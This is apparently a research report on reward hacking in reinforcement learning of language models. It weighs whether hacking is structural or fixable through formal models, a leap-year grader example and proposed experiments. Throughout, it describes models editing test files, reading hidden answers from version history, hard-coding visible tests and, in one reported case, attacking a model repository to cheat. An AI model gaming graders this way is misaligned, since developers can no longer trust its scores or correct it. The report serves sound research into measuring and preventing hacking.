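# Experiments that could show whether reward hacking is structural or fixable

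## Reward hacking, graders and the two accounts

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning model earns a high score in training without doing the task its developers meant the score to measure. The problem, which some researchers call specification gaming, predates today's language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race. Language models that learn to write code have also reward hacked, for example by editing the tests that check their work. Reward hacking has become more serious as models have become more capable. Rogero notes that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

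Both accounts accept that faulty training setups contribute to reward hacking. The hypothesis "that everyone shares", according to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models misbehave, is that some models train in environments where hacking can earn reward or is the only way to earn it. The accounts differ on whether the problem is inherent in the training method and grows with it, or comes from particular faults that developers can find and repair.

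### How outcome-based training works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer gives the model a task and a set of actions, such as running code or searching documents. The model makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training program uses the score to adjust the model's weights. The grader, which many papers call a "verifier", can be a test suite, an answer checker, a second model acting as judge, or some mixture of these. The environment is everything the model can act on during the attempt, including files and software.

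Training is outcome-based when the score depends on the result and not on how the model reached it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can then get the same score if both end in the answer the checker marks as correct.

Many current methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The update then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. A group in which every attempt gets the same score gives no signal, as Barber and Denain explain in a newsletter of the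 research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments.

Suppose a model has to write a function that reports whether a given year is a leap year. Every fourth year is a leap year, except century years that aren't divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. The grader tests the function on 2000, 2023 and 2024, and gives a reward of 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts.

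| Attempts | What the program does | Reward | Really correct? | Push from the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Applies the full rule | 1 | Yes | +0.25 |
| 3 | Accepts every fourth year, `year % 4 == 0` | 1 | No | +0.25 |
| 1 | Accepts every year; the model has edited the test file to agree | 1 | No | +0.25 |
| 2 | Accepts every fourth year but no century years | 0 | No | −0.75 |

The average reward is 6/8, or 0.75, which gives the pushes in the last column. The program that accepts every fourth year gets the same push per attempt as the correct one, but more in total because it appeared three times and the correct program only twice. The two attempts that failed are closer to correct than those three. Their rule is wrong for one year in every 400, while the every-fourth-year rule is wrong for three. The tests happen to include the kind of century year that exposes the smaller error but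 not the kind that exposes the larger one.

If training goes on until all eight attempts use the every-fourth-year rule, all eight will pass, the differences will all be zero, and nothing in this task will push the model away from its mistake.

The table illustrates most of the terms used in the experiments. A false positive is an attempt that earns reward from the grader without doing the task, and the table contains four. An exploit is a way to get reward without doing the task, such as editing the test file or relying on the missing test for 1900. A grader is sound to the extent that it avoids rewarding wrong attempts, so a fully sound grader has no false positives.

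The fourth column requires a reference grader, because the three tests cannot show whether an attempt really succeeded. A reference grader is a more trustworthy check used only for this purpose and never to give reward. Here it could run each program in a clean copy of the environment and compare its answers with a trusted calendar for every year from 1600 to 1999, one full cycle of the rule. If the reference grader were part of the reward, training would push the model toward exploiting that grader's errors too.

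With those verdicts, an experimenter can count hacks in two ways. The hack rate is the share of all attempts that are rewarded but wrong, here four out of eight, or 50%. The hack share is the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong, here four out of six, or about 67%. The two can differ widely. If a task is so hard that only one attempt in eight earns reward, and that attempt used an exploit, the hack rate is 12.5% and the hack share is 100%. With pass-or-fail rewards, the hack share is also the fraction of a group's upward push that goes to wrong work.

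### Tampering and accepted wrong work

The four false positives in the example received the same score for two different reasons. In one attempt, the model tampered with the grading. In the other three, it wrote an ordinary, plausible program with a bug that the tests were too weak to catch.

Tampering means interfering with the check itself or reading answers that the developers meant to keep hidden. NIST, the US standards agency, lists examples from evaluations of released models, in which models modified tests or scoring code and found the answer to a bug-fixing task by searching the project's version history for later versions of the code. Accepted wrong work requires no tampering. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) addresses this case, in which a test suite accepts a patch that does not solve the problem, so training rewards the wrong behaviour.

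Researchers disagree about which of these counts as reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to reward coding models, treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives. An ordinary false positive arises passively from a gap in the tests, while a hack requires the model to actively exploit something. By that definition, the every-fourth-year program is a grading error and only the edited test file is a hack. A hack rate as defined above counts both, which is reasonable for some purposes because the update reinforces both equally, but a single total can hide how much each contributes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against pooling such mechanisms into one rate.

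Keeping them apart is useful in practice because they need different repairs. Changing a grader or environment so that known or suspected exploits no longer earn reward is called hardening. One common form is to run the tests in a separate sandbox that the model cannot modify. This would keep an edited test file from earning reward, but it would not catch the program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. Adding a test for 1900 would catch that program but would not stop the model from editing the test file. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints. Flawed rewards call for a change in what earns reward, while underconstrained environments call for bug fixes and tighter limits. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

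A program that just stores the right answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024 leaves the test file alone, but nobody would call it an honest attempt at the rule, and the Qwen Team class overfitting to visible tests as hacking. If the model instead copies the finished function from the project's history, the code is correct for every year, so a reference grader that checks only the code will record a success. To catch this case, the grader also has to examine the log of the model's actions. Experimenters need to decide how to classify such cases before they start counting, because the decision can change the hack rate considerably.

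### The two accounts

The structural account holds that outcome-based training produces reward hacking under any grader developers could build, and produces more of it as they scale up training. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) calls reward hacking "intrinsic to our current methods of RL". Its author thinks "hacking" is the wrong word, because the model is finding the maximum of the reward function, as training is supposed to make it do, and the developers do not like where the maximum is. They cannot move it to the right place, because that would require knowing every edge case in advance. Longer tasks in richer environments open more routes to reward, and spending more computation on reinforcement learning makes the search through those routes more thorough. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar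 position through a formal argument from the economics of incentives, and call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The Qwen Team also describe it as "not a bug that can be patched".

The essay's author and the Qwen Team claim that reward hacking will always need further fixes, which is compatible with any particular fix working well. The essay's author expects patching to be "highly effective in the short term" and thinks current practice is still far from the best achievable. The Qwen Team say that well-aimed checks suppress hacking in their own training, and conclude that developers must keep improving the grader as the model improves.

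The fixable account holds that reward hacking comes from particular faults in graders and environments, and that developers can remove those faults and keep them from returning with a manageable amount of effort. *We need to RL less*, a LessWrong post, argues for this account with some confidence. It mainly criticizes training on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, and proposes choosing tasks that the model passes in about four tries on average. It grants that other causes exist, but says that "fortunately we know how to address them" by catching hacks during training, making environments harder to hack, and making sure that tasks are solvable without hacking. Wang and Huang, who reject this outlook, describe it as the field's normal practice, in which developers discover a hack, patch the reward, and then do the same for the next hack.

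Whether the cost of repair is bearable depends on who or what does the repairs. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task at roughly $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that each task uses about $2,400 of computing in training. If a repair doubled the price of a $1,000 task, the task would still cost less than that computing. However, one interviewee warned that checking a grader against hacking takes "many many iterations". In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to automate those iterations. One AI agent attacks the grader, another repairs it, and further checks make sure that legitimate solutions still pass. They do not claim that hacking can be fixed for good, but if the fixable account is right, developers would probably use a process like this to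 keep the cost down.

The leap-year task shows how both accounts can seem obvious. A program can pass an added test for 1900 by treating that year as a special case and still get 2100 wrong, and any finite list of tests leaves something out. But the rule repeats every 400 years, so 400 tests in a sealed sandbox would leave very little to exploit and take almost no compute to run. It is unclear which account better fits the tasks developers actually train on, where correct behaviour rarely repeats in a regular cycle.

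Some informed observers decline to choose between the two accounts. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. That sounds like the fixable account, but the post's author is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the training incentives. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the same doubt as a research question, asking whether RL teaches models to hack even when the reward signal is perfect. It might do so, for instance, by making them more persistent or more inclined to think about how they will be evaluated.

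That possibility makes a trained model's behaviour a poor guide to the faults of its grader. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from "task gaming", or cheating on a task set in a prompt. The two often occur together, but task gaming can have other causes, such as training on documents about reward hacking. A model that cheats a user therefore did not necessarily learn to do so from a weak test suite.

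### Why the dispute needs controlled experiments

Ordinary development is badly suited to telling the two accounts apart, because the model, the grader and the amount of training all change at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several sensible measures that were combined in one training effort. The Beam developers graded each submitted patch in a separate environment, removed repository history that could expose the reference solution, and had a model judge examine passing submissions, with zero reward for any it classed as a successful hack. If hacking fell, nobody could tell from that effort alone which measure was responsible, or whether a different starting model would have hacked less anyway. The Qwen Team's advice to strengthen the grader whenever the model outpaces it creates the same problem, because the grader then improves as training increases.

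If a developer's next model hacks half as often on the leap-year task, the developer may have added a test for 1900, the new model may have known the century rule before training, or the run may have stopped before the model found an exploit. The first explanation fits the fixable account, the third fits the structural account, and the second is little evidence for either. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the grader while holding the starting model and the RL compute fixed, then vary the RL compute while holding the grader fixed, and count hacks with the same reference grader throughout. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes part of this experiment, plotting hack frequency against the amount of RL training, and notes that large RL experiments are difficult to run outside the frontier labs.

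## What each account claims and what would refute it

Whether a result counts against an account depends on what its supporters have committed themselves to. Arguments for the structural account often start from a modest point about imperfect graders and end with a prediction about the future of training. They involve three claims of increasing strength:

- The gap claim: any imperfect grader leaves some gap between earning reward and doing the task.
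- The growth claim: if the grader stays the same, the gap widens as RL compute increases.
- The cost claim: no hardening that developers can afford keeps pace.

The gap claim is compatible with the fixable account. Both sides could accept an auditor's finding that some wrong programs pass a popular test suite. The growth claim is also compatible with the fixable account if repairs take little enough effort to repeat. The structural account needs all three claims, so the informative experiments are those that test growth and the effort repairs require.

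### What has to grow

The structural account's growth claim requires a rise in the hack share, the fraction of rewarded attempts that are wrong. This is a stricter test than a rise in the hack rate, the fraction of all attempts that are rewarded but wrong, because the hack rate can rise just because the model earns reward more often. Suppose training raises the share of attempts that earn reward from 10% to 80%, while one in five rewarded attempts is wrong throughout. The hack rate rises from 2% to 16%, but the hack share stays at 20%, so training has not shifted rewarded attempts toward exploits.

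*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, defends a broader version of the growth claim, arguing that no fixed reward stays effective as the model becomes more capable. In this version, capability can come from a better starting model as well as from more RL, and a reward can stop being effective without any hacking. *EvoRS* (2026), which presents a method for revising rewards during training, addresses the second possibility. It reports that under fixed scorers, later responses bunched together in a narrow range of scores, which left little signal for telling better from worse. The leap-year tests also stop providing signal once a model always writes the correct rule, even though the model hasn't exploited them. Only exploitation of the grader supports the growth claim, so this loss of signal is not evidence for it.

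The Qwen Team also report an experiment that fits the growth claim better than the cost claim. They trained a coding model with and without a monitor that penalized suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix online. Without the monitor, a growing fraction of successes relied on such shortcuts. In the monitored run, the team updated the monitor's list of suspicious patterns after each stretch of training. Averaged over three bug-fixing benchmarks, 0.56% of attempts in that run passed the tests by a monitored shortcut, against 28.57% in the unmonitored run. This evidence is limited because the monitor also did the counting, so a shortcut missing from its list would have passed as clean work. The team do not say what the updates cost, which is what the cost claim is about.

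In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models for a few hundred steps, saw no rise in false positives, and left growth as an open hypothesis. That result is weak evidence against the growth claim because the runs were short and hacking can start suddenly.

### What the fixable account has to promise

Developers sometimes present the fixable account as a finding about their own training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, describes an audit of 4,352 attempts that confirmed four hacks, all on the same faulty task. It concludes that "at our model scale" hacking came mainly from defects in tasks and evaluation software. The audit doesn't count ordinary errors as hacks, so it leaves out most of the incorrect work that was accepted. A result at one scale also can't show what would happen at a larger one.

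To be refutable, the claim that reward hacking is fixable has to cover a range of scales. One version is that, for a given family of tasks, some hardening process within a stated budget keeps the hack share below a stated threshold while RL compute rises by a stated factor. Without the budget, a supporter could answer any failure by saying that the developers should have spent more.

A hardening budget works better as a ratio to training compute than as an absolute sum, since larger training runs can support more spending on graders. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If developers agreed to spend at most half that amount on hardening, the limit would be $1,200 per task. A tenfold rise in RL compute per task, at the same prices, would raise the limit to $12,000. The fixable account would survive if hardening cost $8,000 at that scale, but fail if it cost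 $40,000. If the cost kept rising faster than compute, the account would eventually fail under any fixed ratio.

Besides staying within the financial budget, a fix has to leave the hardened grader still accepting legitimate solutions and the trained model about as useful as it would otherwise have been. Without these requirements, a grader could eliminate false positives by rejecting everything, and a developer could do the same by dropping every task that is hard to check.

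| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Gap claim | Nothing, if "imperfect" simply means having false positives |
| Growth claim | The hack share stays flat or falls over the agreed range of RL compute, although the unchanged grader has exploits to find |
| Cost claim | One hardening process keeps the hack share below the threshold over the agreed range and within budget |
| Fixable account | Every serious hardening process breaks the budget, or the cost of staying below the threshold keeps rising faster than RL compute |

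The claims in the last two rows are not equally easy to refute. A single success refutes the cost claim for the range tested, but a single failure may only mean that somebody chose a bad hardening process. Before the experiment, supporters of the fixable account should therefore name the process they expect to work, so that a failure is informative. Supporters of the structural account should name the scale at which they expect that process to break, because otherwise they can always say it will break at the next tenfold increase.

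### Theorems about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved the result that people most naturally cite for the structural account. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses. Each reward ranks policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by the average total they would earn. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

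Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies equally, which makes it useless, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies with near-maximum proxy scores doesn't avoid this result, because those policies also contain an open set.

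Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room only some of the time. A robot that cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

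If only finitely many policies are available, useful imperfect proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one line. Language models choose their words by probability, so the first theorem is closer to their case.

The result from Skalse and colleagues still supports only the gap claim. It shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that training would move from one to the other, and it does not involve RL compute. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies and saw hacking in five of nine settings. The Qwen Team nevertheless cites Skalse and colleagues when calling reward hacking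 an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization toward an imperfect objective.

The definition also covers cases with no false positives. For example, a leap-year grader might accept only correct programs but wrongly reject those that use a calendar library. One model writes an accepted program half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Another writes an accepted program 40% of the time and a correct library program the other 60%. The first model scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4, although the second is always right, so the grader and true correctness are a hackable pair under the definition.

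The same distinction limits an argument from computability. The Qwen Team appeal to Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem rules out a grader that is right about all programs but allows a sound one, since a grader can reject every program that it cannot prove correct. Such a grader would also reject some good programs, and how many it would reject on real tasks is an empirical question.

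Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking so that an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimize. The definition uses a reference policy, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind or in their data. Hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. Laidlaw proves that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A developer can therefore improve the model without seeing the true reward, by training it to maximize this lower bound.

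This weakens the inference from the gap claim to the growth claim, at least for restrained training. The restraint may also keep the model from learning the new strategies that made RL attractive, and any assessment of it should count that loss. Laidlaw's definition of hacking is also lenient compared with hack share, because half of a model's rewarded work could be wrong without counting as hacking, as long as the model did better overall than the reference policy.

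### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang attempt to derive something stronger. They adapt a result of the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort toward the ones their employer can measure. Here the worker is an AI agent and the employer is its developer. The argument rests on five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity. Call their number N.
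2. The evaluation system reduces these N dimensions to a smaller number, K.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
5. With T tools that can work together, the number of quality dimensions is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2. The constant α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters.

The developer values dimension i at wᵢ, and the grader pays rᵢ for it if it is one of the K graded dimensions. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it had weights of its own:

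- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a graded dimension,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an ungraded one.

λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the grader drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent has absorbed from its developer. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

Proposition 1 follows from the first four axioms and these weights. The agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an ungraded dimension and generally puts in less. Its overall division of effort differs from the ideal, and its work is worth less to the developer. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each dimension to the developer's. This ratio is 1 − λ for every ungraded dimension and higher for every graded one, so the agent shifts effort from ungraded dimensions to graded ones.

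The reasoning from the weights is sound, but the second axiom assumes much of what is in dispute. If evaluation covers everything that matters, the proposition doesn't apply. Wang and Huang acknowledge this, and say that full coverage is technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. They may be right about general AI, but they assume, rather than show, that any grader one could build would miss something that matters.

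The axiom also covers graders that the weights do not. It allows any way of reducing N dimensions to K, including adding them up, while the weights describe only graders that ignore some dimensions completely. A grader that reported a single number equal to the work's true value would satisfy the axiom with K = 1, and an agent that maximized this number would divide its effort ideally. The problem shows in Wang and Huang's own argument that an evaluator with one overall score always has K = 1. By that count, the leap-year grader has K = 1 whether it contains three tests or 400, although the longer suite rewards far fewer wrong programs.

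Proposition 1 covers only part of what the two accounts are about, because it is a theorem about neglect of unmeasured quality. *EvalSafetyGap* lists this neglect as one mechanism of reward hacking, separate from exploiting visible tests and from manipulating the grading environment. An agent in the proposition's model works less on what nobody grades, but it never edits a test file.

### A worked example

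A small example, calculated for this report from Wang and Huang's formulas, shows how large the loss can be and whether it grows. It has two quality dimensions, each with a value weight of 1. Only the first is graded, with a reward weight of 1. The example sets λ = 0.5, and the output in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it.

The agent's weights are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the graded dimension and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the ungraded one. Because output is the square root of effort, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, which are 1 and 0.25. It therefore puts 0.8 of its one unit of effort into the graded dimension and 0.2 into the other, while the developer would want 0.5 in each. The value of the work is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.342, about 5% less than the 2√0.5 ≈ 1.414 from an even split.

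With a hundred units of effort, the agent divides them in the same proportions, both values rise tenfold, and the loss is still 5%. In this model, greater capability means a larger budget of effort, so capability alone does not increase the percentage loss.

| Dimensions | Graded | λ | Effort budget | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 22.6% |
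| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% |

Predicting that the loss will grow requires an extra premise, such as a rising λ. As the third row illustrates, the loss would increase if more RL made the agent care less about its developer's goals and more about the grader. The axioms don't imply that λ rises, but Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, so researchers could check whether it rises during training.

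Falling coverage is not a fully dependable premise, because lower coverage does not always mean a larger loss. The loss grows slightly when coverage falls from a half to a third, then shrinks almost to nothing when only one dimension in 100 is graded. The agent still gives the graded dimension about four times as much effort as any other. But that dimension is now a small part of the job, and the agent divides the rest of its effort evenly among the other 99, as the developer would want.

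Wang and Huang conjecture that reward hacking gets worse as agents grow more capable. They assume that evaluation covers less of what more capable agents do, because more complex work is harder to assess. They suggest that beyond some threshold, an agent would gain more by degrading the evaluation than by working. They call the first assumption "plausible but not undeniable" and leave the proof incomplete. The claim that hacking worsens with capability depends on this unproved part of their paper.

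### Does evaluation have to fall behind?

In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang argue for something like the cost claim. By the fifth axiom, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, since every new tool can interact with all existing ones. They assume each graded dimension costs at least some fixed amount to evaluate. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the graded fraction K/N falls toward zero.

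For instance, if every pair of tools interacts (α = 1) and developers can grade five dimensions per tool, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions, of which developers can grade 50. A hundred tools create at least 5,050, of which developers can grade 500, or about 10%.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, illustrates such interactions. In a task to build a database, the tests that the agent can see check three types of query operation one at a time, while hidden tests combine all three in a single query. The benchmark measures reward hacking by the difference between the two scores. Zhang cites its finding that this difference widens by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Some of the difference may arise because combined features are harder to get right, rather than because the agent exploits the visible tests. The finding also concerns the size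 of the task, whereas the growth claim concerns the amount of training.

The hidden tests also illustrate a way to avoid the proposition's conclusion. One query that combines three operations checks three pairs, and a test that used ten tools together would touch 45, though it might not check each thoroughly. The effort needed to check each interaction could therefore fall, whereas Wang and Huang assume it is fixed. Automated hardening of the sort that Zeng, Zhong and colleagues are developing could reduce it further.

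The fifth axiom is also open to question. Wang and Huang defend it by noting that combining tools would have little point if none of them interacted. That argument rules out α = 0, but a constant positive α requires each tool to interact with more and more others as the collection grows. If each tool interacted with four others, ten tools would have 20 interacting pairs and a hundred tools would have 200. A budget proportional to the number of tools could then keep up with the number of pairs.

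On the spending condition, Wang and Huang call quadratic spending "practically unsustainable" and say that no deployed system has shown it. This is an observation about current budgets, and experiments can test it by measuring how much spending it takes to keep the hack share down as tools are added. Wang and Huang propose giving the same base model more tools and measuring quality on the ungraded dimensions, which would test the predicted decline but not the cost of preventing it.

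In the final step of Proposition 2, Wang and Huang claim that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. This step relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls, which they attribute to Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 doesn't state this, and in the worked example the lost value falls from 5.1% to 0.5% as coverage drops from a half to a hundredth. Proposition 2 establishes that coverage shrinks under its conditions, but not that the harm grows.

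### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) approaches the cost claim through information theory. It derives a lower bound on how many bits of information about the developer's true preferences a fixed, outcome-based objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor appears because the objective must identify safe alternatives for all the circumstances in which the first choice is unavailable.

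Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. No developer could supply that much. But the bound depends heavily on its inputs. In their simplified case, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, if one outcome in 100 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the agent's choice must be safe at least half the time. Many test suites are larger than that. Nobody has measured these inputs for a real training task.

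The main theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether any other is. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between them. Real preferences have much more structure. For example, someone who objects to one edited test file will object to nearly all of them.

For the dispute over hardening, the most important assumption is that the developer fixes the objective without learning anything about the particular environment. Hardening doesn't fit this assumption, because developers watch what the model does and then change the grader. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can typically patch any particular failure once somebody has identified it. They are concerned about failures too numerous to exclude in advance, and about catastrophes that leave no opportunity for a patch. Developers usually do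 have an opportunity to patch reward hacking during training, so the claim about how much effort hardening takes depends on how many rounds of repair a training run needs and whether each round takes more effort than the last.

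## Measuring a grader's errors and holding them fixed

To test the growth claim, researchers have to train a model for longer against a grader whose soundness stays the same. "The same soundness" can mean three things, and an experiment that holds the wrong one constant will fail to detect growth even if it happens.

### Three ways to keep soundness the same

The usual measure of a grader's leniency is its false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts it rewards. The true-positive rate is the share of correct attempts it rewards. In the leap-year example, six of the eight attempts were wrong and four of those six earned reward, so the false-positive rate was 4/6, or 67%. Both correct attempts earned reward, so the true-positive rate was 100%.

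An experimenter could hold any of these constant:

- The grading function: the same attempt gets the same reward throughout training.
- The frozen-sample rate: the false-positive rate on a stored set of attempts.
- The current rate: the false-positive rate on whatever the model is producing at that point in training.

Keeping the function unchanged also keeps the frozen-sample rate unchanged, but the current rate can still move. Suppose that later in training, three of eight leap-year programs apply the full rule and five treat every fourth year as a leap year. The tests are the same, and their false-positive rate on the original eight attempts is still 67%. The current rate is now 100%, because the model no longer writes the wrong programs that the tests catch.

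Meanwhile, the hack share has fallen slightly, from four in six (67%) to five in eight (62.5%). A rising false-positive rate is therefore not enough to support the growth claim, which is about the hack share. The false-positive rate ignores correct attempts, so an experiment needs to report both it and the hack share.

A compute experiment should fix the function and report the current rate as an outcome. To hold the current rate constant, the experimenter would have to tighten the grader whenever the model found an exploit, and that is hardening. It would also remove the effect under study. If a is the share of attempts that are correct, F the false-positive rate and T the true-positive rate, then

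hack share = F(1 − a) / [F(1 − a) + Ta].

With F and T constant, the hack share can rise only if the model gets worse at the task. If F is 20% and T is 100%, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% cuts the hack share from 44% to about 5%. The experiment would seem to show that training reduces hacking, but only because somebody kept repairing the grader.

When the model can act on its environment, holding the grading function fixed requires defining an attempt as everything the model did. A grader that runs whatever test file it finds then counts as the same function before and after the model learns to edit that file. If the grader is a judge model, the experimenter also has to keep its weights, prompt and sampling settings the same.

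Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training against a fixed pass-or-fail grader. The set of wrong answers that the grader accepts never changes, but the model can learn to produce them more often. Under idealized, noise-free training and a grader that never rejects a correct answer, they prove that the hack share q grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

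Here h, g and n are the directions of change in the model's weights that most increase the probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The second term is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it gets larger as the hack share rises, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. If it is negative enough, the hack share falls. A fixed, faulty grader therefore makes it possible for the hack share to grow but doesn't guarantee it.

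Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether any accepted answers are wrong. The rewards and updates would be the same either way, so measuring the current rate of wrong acceptances requires a reference grader. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about correctness, but a developer who spots an edited test file in the log does.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that almost every published error rate it collected was a frozen-sample rate, measured on a fixed set of outputs. In one exception, a grader working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison involved no RL, but it shows how much a grader's error rate can depend on the model it grades. Gupta and Joshi recommend that training studies measure error rates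 on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

A current error rate can also mislead if it combines different kinds of failure. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers a grader that checks only one of several requirements, such as the answer's format. The grader's score is how often it ranks a full success above a failure, with ties counting half. As the model masters the format, most remaining failures have other causes, and the format check cannot distinguish them from successes. On a set of maths word problems, the score of a perfect format check fell from 0.922 to 0.519, close to chance, although it still judged format just as accurately. In a separate study on heart recordings, retraining such a check on the model's current outputs made it worse, because those outputs contained few of the failures it was meant to catch.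 Experimenters should therefore report current error rates separately for each kind of failure and not treat a falling score as proof that the grader has deteriorated.

### Why tolerance of random errors does not carry over

Several studies have found that RL tolerates a fairly inaccurate grader. Most of this evidence comes from random errors, which experimenters create by flipping correct verdicts with a fixed probability.

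Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain the tolerance with Youden's index, J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0. With pass-or-fail rewards, J is also the average difference in reward between a correct attempt and a wrong one. In the simplest version of their model of GRPO, the share of wrong attempts, p, changes at the rate

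−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the updates and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. If J is above zero, wrong attempts die out, and a lower J only makes this slower. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. If J is below zero, wrong attempts take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 13% of held-out problems on the first try. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards and 18.6% at J = 0.7. At J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives (correct attempts that the grader rejects) and 14.6% when they were all false positives (incorrect attempts that it accepts). It solved 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. The results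 follow the direction the theory predicts, but the runs were too short to show whether training with noisy rewards would eventually match training with clean ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. With some probability (the noise rate), they inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. Average scores stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Inverting a group's results exactly reverses the update from that group, so at a noise rate of 20% the average update is 60% of the correct one (80% minus 20%). Inverting 10% of individual attempts seemed to do more damage than inverting 10% of groups, although only a few runs support that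 comparison.

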